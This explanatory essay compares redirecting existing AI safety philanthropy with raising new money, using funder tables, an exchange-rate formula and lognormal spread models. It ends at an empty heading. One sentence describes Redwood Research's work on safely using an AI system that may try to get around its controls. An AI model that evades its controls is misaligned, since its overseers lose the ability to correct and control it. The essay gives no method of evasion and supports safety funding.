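# Redirecting existing money or raising new money for AI safety: how the two compare

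## The two ways to increase what AI safety funding achieves

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, whether through human misuse or by acting outside human control. Foundations and wealthy individuals pay for much of this work. The funders covered in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave a little under $0.6 billion in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

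Someone with a year and a salary to put into making AI safety funding achieve more can try to redirect existing money or raise new money. To redirect money, she might argue to a foundation's staff that one research area they support is no longer producing much and that a neglected one could use the money. If they agree, some of next year's grants go to different people, but the total stays the same. To raise new money, she might approach people who give nothing to AI safety, such as a software founder who has just sold his company and is thinking of endowing a hospital wing. If she persuades a few of them to fund AI safety instead, the total grows. To choose between the two, she needs to know what a redirected dollar adds, what an additional dollar adds, and how many of each a year of work is likely to produce.

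### Terms

An *option* is anything a funder can spend AI safety money on, whether a grant, an organisation, a research area or a programme. The RAND Corporation's research on protecting AI models from theft is an option, and so is AI policy research as a whole.

The *value per dollar* of an option, written v, is the expected good that the next dollar does there, measured on one scale for all options. It is also called marginal cost-effectiveness. The field has no agreed unit for it. According to the *Glossary of Terms* of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, the largest funder), its staff often ask how much a grant reduces the chance of a catastrophe that endangers billions of people. If $1 million for a testing laboratory lowers that chance ten times as much as $1 million for a newsletter, the laboratory has ten times the value per dollar.

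The next dollar given to an organisation may achieve more or less than its average past dollar. If an organisation spent $10 million and produced ten useful results, it averaged one per million. But if its staff did their best projects first, the next million would pay for the project they ranked eleventh and yield perhaps a third of a result. A funder with a million to give should judge the grant by that third of a result, not by the past average. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), the research group Forethought asked for $2.4 million to cover a baseline budget to June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. The extra $1.5 million would pay for more researchers and for fellowships and events, and its value per dollar could be well above or below that of keeping the present team.

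The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, bases its grant-making procedure on marginal value. It asks a panel of recommenders to state, for each applicant, how the value of another dollar changes as the grant grows. After a 2025 round of $34.92 million, the organisers simulated budgets $5 million and $15 million larger and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, would have received $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, would have received $220,000 and then $990,000. Some of that contrast may come from a change in how the simulation divided the last $10 million among recommenders, and all of it rests on the judgement of twelve people rather than on measured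 outcomes. Still, which organisation came first clearly depended on how much money each already had.

A *funding bar* is the value per dollar below which a funder declines to give. In global health, Open Philanthropy's glossary puts the bar at roughly $50 for each year of healthy life saved. For catastrophic risks, staff instead rank grants in five tiers, and tier 5 is the lowest they will consider. A good proposal can still fall below the bar. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of the funder's AI and biosecurity grantmaking expects to keep refusing many good proposals while spending much more overall.

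A *pool* is money that one or more funders have already committed to AI safety, such as the $34.92 million in the Tallinn round. A *moved dollar* is one that a funder shifts from one option in the pool (the source, worth v_s per dollar) to another (the destination, worth v_d per dollar), which adds v_d − v_s. If a funder moves money from a conference worth 2 units per dollar to a research team worth 5, each moved dollar adds 3 units.

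A *new dollar* enters AI safety from outside. It does good worth v_n, but its owner would otherwise have used it for something worth v_o, so it adds v_n − v_o. If the founder's hospital wing is worth 1 unit per dollar and the training course he funds instead is worth 4, each new dollar also adds 3, and the exchange rate between the two kinds of dollar, (v_d − v_s) / (v_n − v_o), is one in this invented case. People easily forget the subtraction. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* applies it to people starting charities. If a thoughtful donor had not paid for the new project, they would have paid for something else of value, so funding the project adds only the difference.

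*Idle money* is money set aside for AI safety but not yet granted to anyone. In September 2026, according to Manifund, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Any of that money without a recipient is still idle.

A single funder can supply all of these at once, which makes yearly totals hard to interpret. Coefficient Giving, for example, works on about a dozen causes. If it moves a dollar from malaria prevention to AI safety in 2026, that is a new dollar, with a v_o that may be high. If it instead takes a dollar it had reserved for AI safety in 2030 and spends it in 2026, that dollar was idle money, and the field only gets it four years sooner. Both raise the 2026 total by the same amount.

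### What the money buys and who supplies it

Most grants pay for technical research, evaluation of AI systems, policy work or the training of researchers. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples of each. In technical research, Coefficient Giving has supported Redwood Research, which develops ways to use an AI system safely even if the system is trying to get around its controls. It also paid for Cybench, a set of tests from Stanford University that developers and government institutes run on new models to see how well they can attack computer systems. Its policy grants have gone to think tanks such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security. It has also backed MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

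Grant sizes have risen sharply. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. By contrast, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, gives individuals grants that start at about $100.

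The table shows Manifund's estimates as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Whose money it gives | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own; it holds a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | $60M | $200M |
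| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, and from 2026 also Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Several donors | about $15M | $40M |
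| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | about $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | Donors who use its platform | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund (until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund) | Public donations | $1.2M | $4M |
| Sum of the rows (arithmetic) | | about $0.57B | about $1.85B |

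The totals simply add up the rows, so dollars that appear in two rows are counted twice. For example, AISTOF had given $2.8 million of its 2026 money through Manifund by 1 November. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to matter, which is true of overlaps this size.

The bigger doubts are about what each row includes. Coefficient Giving's $409 million for 2025 combines two of its funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. The funder's own figure for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding is $351 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) attributes only about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants to AI. Using these two narrower figures lowers the 2025 sum to about $0.5 billion. Including the funding that the table omits would raise the sum. It leaves out several smaller givers, such as the Future of Life Institute ($7 million in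 2025), and all government budgets.

The figures in the 2026 column are even less certain. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. A mid-2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) had doubled what Longview appeared to have moved by June to get about $350 million for the year, so the estimate for Longview fell by $150 million within months. AISTOF's $40 million comes from private communications, while Manifund's grants database lists $25 million, and Manifund calls such totals best guesses for funders who do not report. About $1.8 billion is a fair working figure for 2026, but the second digit is unreliable.

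The column is more reliable for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August, about as much as in all of 2025. It supplies about 72% of the 2025 sum and 54% of the 2026 sum (calculated), so a large part of the audience for anyone trying to redirect existing money works in one organisation.

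Few of the funders behind this growth are new. According to the bulletin's mid-2026 edition, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and AI's fame had not yet brought in much money from new supporters. The later table shows only a partial change. It now lists Astralis and the Beckers fund separately, but nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round came from Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving. Large gifts from AI company staff could change this if there are enough grantmakers to handle them.

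### Why the size of the pool matters

If better choices made the $1.85 billion do 10% more good, the gain would equal that of an extra $185 million spent as effectively as the average dollar in the pool. In a simple model, funders could achieve this by moving a tenth of the money from options of average value to options twice as good.

Fundraising rarely brings in $185 million. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes this as a major success. Astralis raised and spent a little over $30 million in its first 18 months. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund granted just over $1 million to frontier AI projects in those six months.

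Much of what organisations call fundraising brings no new money into the field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support to Scale Frontier AI* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters. The money was new income for FAR.AI, a research organisation, but whatever those three gave came from the existing pool of AI safety funding.

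The argument from pool size is older than the present funding boom. Around 2014 the researcher Katja Grace applied it to philanthropy in general in *Cause prioritization research*. Americans gave over $300 billion a year. If $5 million of research improved the use of 0.1% of that, or $300 million a year, by 5%, the gain would be worth $15 million a year. Over ten years that is $150 million, thirty times the cost. *Marginally More Effective Altruism* makes a similar argument about donors who will never choose the best charities. They give so much that a slight improvement in how their money is used could be worth a lot.

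But the argument depends entirely on Grace's 5%, which is an assumption. Her own examples show how hard it is to check. Donors had cited the Copenhagen Consensus Center, which ranks ways of spending aid, in decisions on at least $5 billion, but she thought it was probably hard to find out how much the rankings had changed those decisions. The Pew-MacArthur Results First Initiative, which helps American states compare the costs and benefits of public programmes, claimed a smaller but more definite result, that six states had redirected $38 million.

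No one can improve how all the existing money is spent, and the share that one person's argument can reach varies enormously. About 40 people can approve quick grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Helping one of them choose 10% better adds the equivalent of $40,000 to $50,000, and a single new donor could easily give more than that. The same 10% improvement at Coefficient Giving would be worth $100 million. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so influencing its grants requires persuading fewer people than one might expect.

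The $185 million figure also depends on new money doing as much good as the average existing dollar. New money could do less good if the best options are already fully funded, or more if new donors can pay for things that present funders will not. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, partly because Good Ventures passes over some strong options, such as certain conservative policy groups. But Coefficient Giving was looking for donors at the time, and it made the estimate before the year in which its own AI safety giving nearly tripled.

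## How many new dollars a moved dollar is worth

A moved dollar adds the difference between destination and source, v_d − v_s, and a new dollar adds the difference between its new use and its old one, v_n − v_o. Suppose that M moved dollars do exactly as much good as N new ones:

M × (v_d − v_s) = N × (v_n − v_o)

Dividing both sides by M and by (v_n − v_o) gives the exchange rate R, the number of new dollars that match one moved dollar:

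R = N / M = (v_d − v_s) / (v_n − v_o)

Someone who moves $1 million achieves as much as someone who raises $2 million if R is 2, or $500,000 if R is 0.5.

The unit of value cancels out, which helps because the field has not agreed on one. A funder who believes a testing laboratory does ten times as much good per dollar as a newsletter can calculate R without knowing how much either lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The formula stops making sense if v_o is larger than v_n, because the donor's original plan was then better and nobody should try to raise the money.

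The values in the examples below are invented unless a source is named. For now, assume that people know all four values, that an option does the same amount of good per dollar no matter how much money it receives, and that moving and raising money cost nothing.

### New money that goes to the same destination

Suppose a fundraiser can send new money wherever she likes and picks the same destination as the person moving money, so v_n = v_d. Suppose also that her donors would otherwise have spent the money on something worth nothing, so v_o = 0. Then

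R = (v_d − v_s) / v_d = 1 − v_s / v_d

A moved dollar does as much good at its destination as a new dollar would, but the source loses the good that dollar would have done there. R, the number of new dollars a moved dollar is worth, is therefore 0.9 if the destination is ten times as good as the source, 0.5 if it is twice as good, and 0.17 if it is 1.2 times as good. R is 1 only if the money was doing no good at the source, and above 1 only if it was doing harm there.

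*The most valuable dollars aren't owned by us*, a post from the donation platform FarmKind, puts the figure far lower, estimating that improving an existing donor's choice does about 5% as much good as persuading a new donor to support a highly effective charity. In the formula above, an R of 0.05 means that the source is already 95% as good as the destination. The author gives no calculation for the 5%, but reasons that donors can tell good charities from mediocre ones and can hardly tell which of the good ones is best, so switching between good ones gains little on average. The 5% would be much too low if charities differ so widely that the best beats the second-best by more than the good ones beat the mediocre, which the author concedes in a footnote is possible.

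But v_o is often more than zero. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, points out that a donor might otherwise have given the money to another organisation. The exchange rate R is then (v_d − v_s) / (v_d − v_o), so a moved dollar is worth more than a new one whenever the source is worse than the donor's other plans. If the source is worth 1 and the destination 10, R is 0.9 when the new money would otherwise have paid for a luxury holiday worth 0, and 1.8 when it would have gone to a charity worth 5. A fundraiser who wins donors away from good charities therefore adds less per dollar than one who finds people who would otherwise give nothing.

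### New money that follows the existing pool

A fundraiser may have little say over what donors do once they take an interest in AI safety. If the new donors copy the existing funders, each new dollar is worth as much as the average existing dollar. Suppose half the existing money goes to options worth 1 per dollar and half to options worth 10. A new dollar is then worth 5.5, still assuming that its outside use is worth nothing. Moving a dollar from the worse half to the better half adds 9, so R is 9 / 5.5, or about 1.64.

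One reader of *The most valuable dollars aren't owned by us* disputed the 5% estimate with the example of a donor who thinks animal charities do ten times as much good per dollar as global health charities. This donor expects new donors to give 80% of their money to global health and the rest to animal charities. A new dollar is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, while a dollar moved from global health to animals adds 10 − 1 = 9, so the reader concluded that the moved dollar matters more than three times as much. Another reader asked how anyone could be so sure that other careful donors were wrong. The first replied that the tenfold figure already allowed for this, because a rough calculation might give a twentyfold difference, and disagreement from thoughtful people should shrink that number before anyone uses it.

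More generally, let the better option be g times as good as the worse one, and let p be the share of new money that goes to the better one. Then

R = (g − 1) / (1 + p(g − 1))

The table gives R for several gaps, calculated from this formula.

| How many times better the better option is | All new money goes to it | Half goes to it | A fifth goes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
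| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.64 | 3.21 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 4.76 |

Where the new money goes affects the ranking as much as the gap does. At a tenfold gap, R runs from 0.9 to 3.2 depending only on that choice. At a gap of 1.2, a new dollar is worth more than a moved one in every column. However large the gap, R never exceeds 1/p, where p is the share of new money that goes to the better option. If new donors send half their money there, a moved dollar is worth at most two new ones. At a tenfold gap, a fundraiser whose advice raises that share from a fifth to the whole raises the value of each new dollar from 2.8 to 10.

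A new dollar can also do more good than a moved one if the new donor is free to fund things that existing funders refuse. Coefficient Giving, for example, estimated that it could offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant. If that marginal grant is worth 1 per dollar, an adviser might be able to move Good Ventures' money only to options worth 2, while a new donor could fund something worth 4. Moving a dollar would then add 1 and a new dollar would add 4, so R would be 0.25 even though the move doubles the dollar's value.

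### A source that does harm

Some work that funders support as AI safety may speed up dangerous capabilities, which would make v_s negative. Taking a dollar away from such work does good in itself. If a dollar adds −5 at the source and 10 at the destination, moving it adds 15. A new dollar given to the destination adds 10, so R is 1.5. If new money instead splits evenly between the two, a new dollar adds only 2.5 and R rises to 6.

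Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, models a safety fund with this problem. An intermediary arranges deals in which competing AI companies share computing power and data. It charges them a fee that matches the extra danger the deals create, and it spends the fees on alignment research. Some of that research also advances capabilities. Let c, between 0 and 1, be the overlap between the research and capabilities work. In a simplified notation, the contribution of each dollar to the race between safety and capabilities is

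a(1 − c) − bc

Here a is larger when a dollar buys more safety and when dangerous deployment is further away, and b is larger when a dollar speeds up capabilities more and when more safety work remains to be done. The contribution turns negative once the overlap exceeds a / (a + b). Below that critical value, a large enough fund can bring safety to the required level in time, but the fund must be larger the closer the overlap is to the critical value. At or above it, no amount of money is enough, and the only remedy is to reduce the overlap.

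Moving existing money can sometimes help when adding new money cannot. If a and b both equal 1, the critical overlap is one half. A dollar spent on research with an overlap of 0.2 adds 0.6, and a dollar spent on research with an overlap of 0.8 subtracts 0.6. Moving a dollar from the high-overlap research to the low-overlap research therefore adds 1.2, twice what a new dollar adds at an overlap of 0.2. New money split evenly between the two adds nothing.

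Kapelko also considers a stricter version in which safety knowledge builds up over time. Once the fund is large, a hundred times as much money cuts the time safety needs to about a tenth, but the time available to about a hundredth. So with any overlap above zero, a large enough fund leaves too little time for safety.

Nobody has measured a, b or the overlap of actual grant portfolios, so the model cannot show which side of the line current funding falls on. Kapelko notes that funders now choose grants without measuring the overlap, and that researchers still dispute how much safety interpretability work (the study of what happens inside AI models) provides. The paper also describes a well-funded intermediary above the critical overlap as strictly worse than doing nothing, but its theorem proves only that safety loses the race, which in the model would happen without the fund too. Elsewhere,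 the paper describes the same funding as better than doing nothing.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares sources of computing power for safety research inside one AI company, rather than sources of grant money. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 45% serving customers and 5% in safety research. A regulator wants more for safety and can take it from either of the other two. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of AI progress unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows progress. Slower progress lowers risk by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each more dangerous level of capability arrives, but it also raises risk because the company spends more months at each level, and each month carries some risk.

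In the baseline scenario, the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure by more than five to one. A unit of computing power taken from capability research cuts 25% more risk than a unit taken from customers. If only catastrophe risk counts, capability research has negative value and serving customers has none, so the exchange rate between them is 1.25 (calculated). But when Gan lowers the productivity of safety research below 16% of the baseline, slowing capability research becomes the worse choice, because the extra months bring more exposure and little learning.

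The ranking can also change once customers' losses count. A slowdown delays the finished system, so capability research releases its computing power later. If customers could use all of that power immediately, taking resources from them cuts more risk per unit of service lost than taking resources from capability research (0.084 against 0.062). If they could use none of it, capability research is the better source, at 0.111. When capability research starts with more than 64% of the company's computing power, it is the better source however much customers could use. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 as suggesting that research has more than this share, since at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

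The 25% figure should not be applied to grants. Gan takes the scenario's risk levels, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and makes an assumption about how risk grows with capability. The model contains only one company, with a deadline in place of a rival. For grants too, the sign of v_s can depend on how good the safety research is, so a funder cannot determine the sign by checking whether a project advances capabilities.

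### Better giving outside the field

The same subtraction applies to money outside AI safety. For example, a science foundation might shift part of its computing budget towards making AI systems harder to steal. If an adviser persuades a foundation to move $1 million from a project worth 0 units per dollar to one worth 10, she adds 10 million units of value. To add as much, an adviser to a funder of excellent projects would have to move $1 million from a project worth 95 units per dollar to one worth 105. That is probably harder, because few projects are worth 105 and the funder has already looked for them.

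*A model estimating the value of research influencing funders*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, applies this reasoning to reports that try to change funders' decisions. The model multiplies the chance that a report changes a decision by the money at stake, the gain in value per dollar, and the number of years before the funder would have changed course anyway. In one comparison, a funder of animal welfare goes from paying $20 to paying $10 to avert each DALY (the equivalent of one lost year of healthy life), while another funder goes from $6 to $5. Each $1,000 then averts 50 more DALYs in the first case and 33 more in the second, so the improvement by the funder that started out less cost-effective is worth one and a half times as much.

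But a weak starting point is no advantage if the money moves to a use that is only slightly better. In two of the model's global health examples, the report influences about $257,000 each (calculated from the model's figures). One funder goes from $20,000 to $250 per DALY and averts about 1,000 more DALYs. Another goes from $1,000 to $100 per DALY and averts about 2,300 more. The second funder gains more than twice as much because its money reaches a better option, even though its effectiveness rises only tenfold, compared with eightyfold for the first. When the original use is nearly worthless, the gain is roughly the value of the new use.

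Moving money between weak options does much good only when the sums are large. *Marginally More Effective Altruism* uses the Azim Premji Foundation in India as an example. The author imagines it improving from 1 to 10 on a scale where the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends score 100. Each dollar would gain 9 units, so R is only 0.09 compared with new money for those charities. Across $20 billion, though, the gain would equal that from giving those charities $1.8 billion in new money. The author admits that these numbers are largely made up.

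The total size of a pool can also be much larger than the amount anyone can influence. The same post mentions the $44 billion in grants that DAFgiving360, an American charity, has made from accounts it holds for donors. A commenter explained that the donors choose the recipients and that DAFgiving360 approves almost every request, so its staff have little to redirect. The author accepted the correction.

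A Founders Pledge staff member raised a different objection in the comments. The organisation had discussed many times whether to encourage better giving within fields such as American education or the arts. It concluded that aiming for "better" instead of "best" would be a kind of value drift, which would reduce its impact in the medium and long term. Suppose an adviser directs $100 million a year to options worth 100 units of value per dollar. If a looser standard lowers the average to 90, the adviser loses 1 billion units a year, which cancels the gain from moving another $100 million from options worth 0 to options worth 10.

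The same staff member still thought the idea deserved attention and gave an example. Suppose one programme saves a life for $1 million and another does so for $100,000. Shifting $1 billion from the first to the second saves 9,000 more lives. A charity that saves a life for $5,000 would need $45 million to save as many, which puts R at 0.045 (calculated). The shift is worth making if it costs less than $45 million. The staff member suggested taking a job in government or at a large foundation as one way to find such opportunities. The worry about drift applies much less to these jobs, because an employee of a foundation that funds only American education is not drawing money away from the best options. It applies mainly to advisers whose donors would otherwise have given to better options.

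### Amount times average quality

The total good that a pool does, V, is the amount of money in it, B, times the average value per dollar, q:

V = B × q

An extra dollar spent at average quality adds q, and raising average quality by one unit adds B, so increasing either factor raises the return to increasing the other. If fundraisers double the pool and advisers double its average quality, the total value becomes four times as large. Either change alone would add as much value as the original pool produced. Together they add three times that much rather than twice, because the new money is also spent twice as well.

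Because AI safety funding has grown, the 10% improvement that is worth $185 million in 2026 would have been worth only $57 million in 2025. This growth raises the value of work that influences a share of the whole pool, such as research that changes how most funders choose grants, but not the value of advising a grantmaker with a fixed budget.

Moving money also makes raising it more worthwhile. Take again the pool with half its money at 1 and half at 10, where new donors copy existing ones and R is 1.64. If funders move half of the money at 1 to 10, three quarters of the pool is at 10, a new dollar is worth 7.75, and R falls to 1.16. Once eight ninths of the pool is at 10, a new dollar is worth 9, and moving a dollar from 1 to 10 also adds 9. Beyond that point, someone who can raise a dollar as easily as she can move one should raise it.

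## How widely AI safety options differ in value per dollar

How much a moved dollar is worth compared with a new one depends on the difference in value per dollar between the grant it leaves and the grant it goes to. A funder comparing two grants can estimate that difference directly. For a pool of several hundred grants, she needs to know how value per dollar varies across the pool, because moving money achieves a lot if a few grants do most of the good, but little if most are about equally good.

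### A model of the spread

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value per dollar follows the bell-shaped normal curve, is a common way to describe this variation. Values tend to follow this distribution when they are products of several independent factors. For instance, the value of a research project might be the chance that it succeeds, times the chance that AI companies adopt the result, times the amount of risk the result removes. A project that is twice as good as another on all three factors is eight times as valuable.

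The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of value per dollar. If σ is 0.5, an option one standard deviation above the median does 1.6 times as much good per dollar as the median option. This multiple rises to 2.7 if σ is 1 and 7.4 if σ is 2.

Suppose that every option receives the same amount of money, that funders know the true values, and that an option's value per dollar stays the same however much it receives. The best tenth of options are then those more than 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of the logarithmic scale. To find their share of all the good done, count each option in proportion to the good it does. The result is another bell curve of the same width, with its centre σ standard deviations higher. The cutoff is now only 1.28 − σ standard deviations above the centre, so the best tenth do a share Φ(σ − 1.28) of the good, where Φ(x) is the fraction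 of a normal distribution that lies below x. They do it with a tenth of the money, so

value of the best tenth / average value = Φ(σ − 1.28) / 0.1

If σ is 1, the best tenth of options produce 39% of the value, or 3.9 times the average per dollar. Moving a dollar from an average option to the best tenth therefore adds 2.9 times the average value. A newly raised dollar adds the average value if new donors divide their money among options as the existing pool does and would otherwise have done nothing useful with it. In that case, redirecting a dollar does 2.9 times as much good as raising one, so R is 2.9.

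The table gives this model's results for three spreads. The 90th-percentile option beats 90% of the others, and the 10th-percentile option beats 10%.

| σ | 90th percentile ÷ 10th percentile | Best tenth ÷ average | R if new money copies the pool | R if new money goes to the best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 13 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 168 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 0.87 |

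If new money is spread across options in the same way as existing money, moving a dollar to the best tenth of options does more good than adding a new dollar once the spread in value per dollar, σ, exceeds 0.44. At that spread, the option at the 90th percentile is only about three times as good as the one at the 10th. If new money also goes to the best tenth, a moved dollar does less good than a new one (R stays below 1) however wide the spread, because the option it came from loses that funding.

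R cannot exceed 9 for the best tenth of options, because even if they did all the good, they would be ten times as good as the average. A higher R requires picking out a smaller group. The best hundredth are 9 times as good as the average if σ is 1, and 37 times if σ is 2.

When options differ widely in value per dollar, finding a good destination matters much more than finding a bad source. Taking the dollar from the worst half of the options instead of from an average one raises R by a third if σ is 0.5 (from 1.2 to 1.6), but by only about 14% if σ is 2 (from 6.6 to 7.6). With the wider spread, the average option is already so far below the best that taking the dollar from a worse one adds relatively little.

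### How much charities and programmes differ in general

The best-known evidence for large differences comes from global health. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), Toby Ord compared 108 interventions using estimates from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. They averted between 0.02 and 300 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best did 15,000 times as much good per dollar as the worst and 60 times as much as the median. A funder who split money equally among them would get 80% of the benefit from the top 20%.

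Ord accepts that the real differences may be smaller than estimated. But even if the best interventions are only a tenth as good as they look, and the worst are ten times better, a factor of 150 remains. He also concludes that moving a budget to a programme that saves ten times as many lives for the same price does almost as much good as giving that programme the same amount of new money (an R of 0.9). If the new money were spent like the existing budget instead, R would be much higher. In the lognormal model, an 80/20 split implies a σ of about 1.7. At that spread, a dollar moved from the average to the best tenth of options does as much good as 5.6 new dollars spent like the existing budget (calculated).

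In 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), Benjamin Todd looks for the same pattern elsewhere. He collected every comparison he could find, from British public health to American crime policy and climate measures. The table shows some of them, with the spreads converted from base-10 logarithms to σ.

| Set of interventions | σ | Best 2.5% ÷ average |
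|---|---|---|
| Health in poorer countries (the edition Ord used) | 2.2 | 11 |
| Health in poorer countries (next edition) | 1.7 | 10 |
| Public health in the UK | 2.6 | 15 |
| US social programmes with positive benefits | 1.6 | 16 |
| US criminal justice programmes only | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| US school education programmes only | 1.6 | 6 |
| Ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 1.4 | 8 |
| Ways of getting Americans to vote | 0.9 | 2.7 (best single tactic) |

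The σ column can be a poor guide to the top of a distribution. If health interventions followed a true lognormal distribution with a σ of 2.2, the best 2.5% would be 24 times as good as the average, but in the data they are only 11 times as good. This is partly because some very poor interventions, such as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, increase the standard deviation without making the best ones any better. The figures for the top 2.5% are also noisy because they are often based on three or four interventions.

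Across the larger datasets, the top 2.5% were 8 to 20 times as good as the average. Todd thinks the true figure, looking ahead, is 3 to 10 times, and more likely near the lower end. This is partly because errors in the estimates exaggerate the spread, and partly because other funders have already taken some of the best opportunities, as the Gates Foundation and international agencies have done with childhood vaccination. Many programmes also have side benefits that the main measure leaves out, and counting them can narrow the gaps.

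He also gives reasons the spread could be larger. The same intervention can do far more good in one place than in another. The malaria death rate in Burkina Faso is about five times Kenya's and about 50 times India's, so a bed net does more good there. The datasets also leave out research and lobbying, which are hard to test in trials but have produced some of philanthropy's greatest successes. Including them might widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10, though he admits this is mostly an impression.

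In the lognormal model, Todd's range of 3 to 10 corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and 1.3. Moving a dollar from an option of average value to the best tenth of options is worth as much as raising between 1.2 and 4.0 new dollars and dividing them in the same proportions as existing funding (calculated).

### The case for smaller differences

The essayist Brian Tomasik argues that people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, exaggerate how much charities differ. He suspects that many charities differ by at most a factor of 10 to 100, and that charities within one field usually differ by less than about 5, though later in the essay he puts the limit for one field at 10. These estimates are of expected value as someone would judge it after years of study, and they cover only charities that most people would consider potentially important.

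His main argument is that a charity ten times as good as another on its main goal is unlikely to be ten times as good in its indirect effects, such as training staff or attracting new people to the cause. In his example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main goal and charity B scores 1. On three side effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 147. In AI safety, a research project that finds nothing may still train a researcher who does useful work later, and such training is a large part of what many projects produce.

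Tomasik also argues that people move between causes. If 5% of the people a weak project attracts go on to a much better one, the weak project has about 5% of the better one's value, even if it achieves nothing itself. A very good charity also tends to attract money from others, so an additional dollar is less valuable to it than its record suggests. He accepts that some academics matter hundreds of times more to their field than others do, but thinks those academics already have grants.

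These arguments work well against claims that one charity is thousands of times as good as another, but they do much less to establish a limit of five, which is Tomasik's overall judgement. The first example still ends with a ratio of 147, and a 5% flow of people between projects allows one to be 20 times as good as another. The argument about other donors also assumes that those donors recognise the best charities and want the same things from them. Tomasik points out that donors have no common measure of good, as investors do with profit, so gaps can last.

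In an example Tomasik gives, a fundraiser can, with the same effort, either raise $500 from people who would not have given at all or win $600 from existing donors to weaker charities. Her best choice depends on how much better her charity is than theirs. If it is five times as good, Tomasik's lower limit for a single field, the $600 is worth as much as $480 in new money, and she should look for new donors. If it is ten times as good, his upper limit, the $600 is worth $540, and she should approach the existing ones (calculated).

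If new money is spread across options in the same way as existing money, though, and his fivefold or tenfold limit is the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles, then σ is 0.63 or 0.90, and a dollar moved to the best tenth of options is worth 1.6 or 2.5 new dollars, respectively (calculated). Even someone who accepts his view should therefore prefer moving a dollar to raising a new one that goes to an average option, as long as they know which options are best.

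Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. In Ord's data, the best intervention is 15,000 times as good as the worst and 60 times as good as the median, but the top 2.5% are only 11 times as good as the average, because a few excellent interventions pull the average far above the median. Ratios to the worst intervention are almost useless for estimating R, since they can become arbitrarily large if some intervention achieves nearly nothing. The largest claimed differences also tend to be between problems. 80,000 Hours thinks that problem areas often differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, much more than solutions to one problem do. Those larger gaps don't apply to someone moving money within AI safety, who has already chosen the problem.

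### Why the health figures may not apply to AI safety

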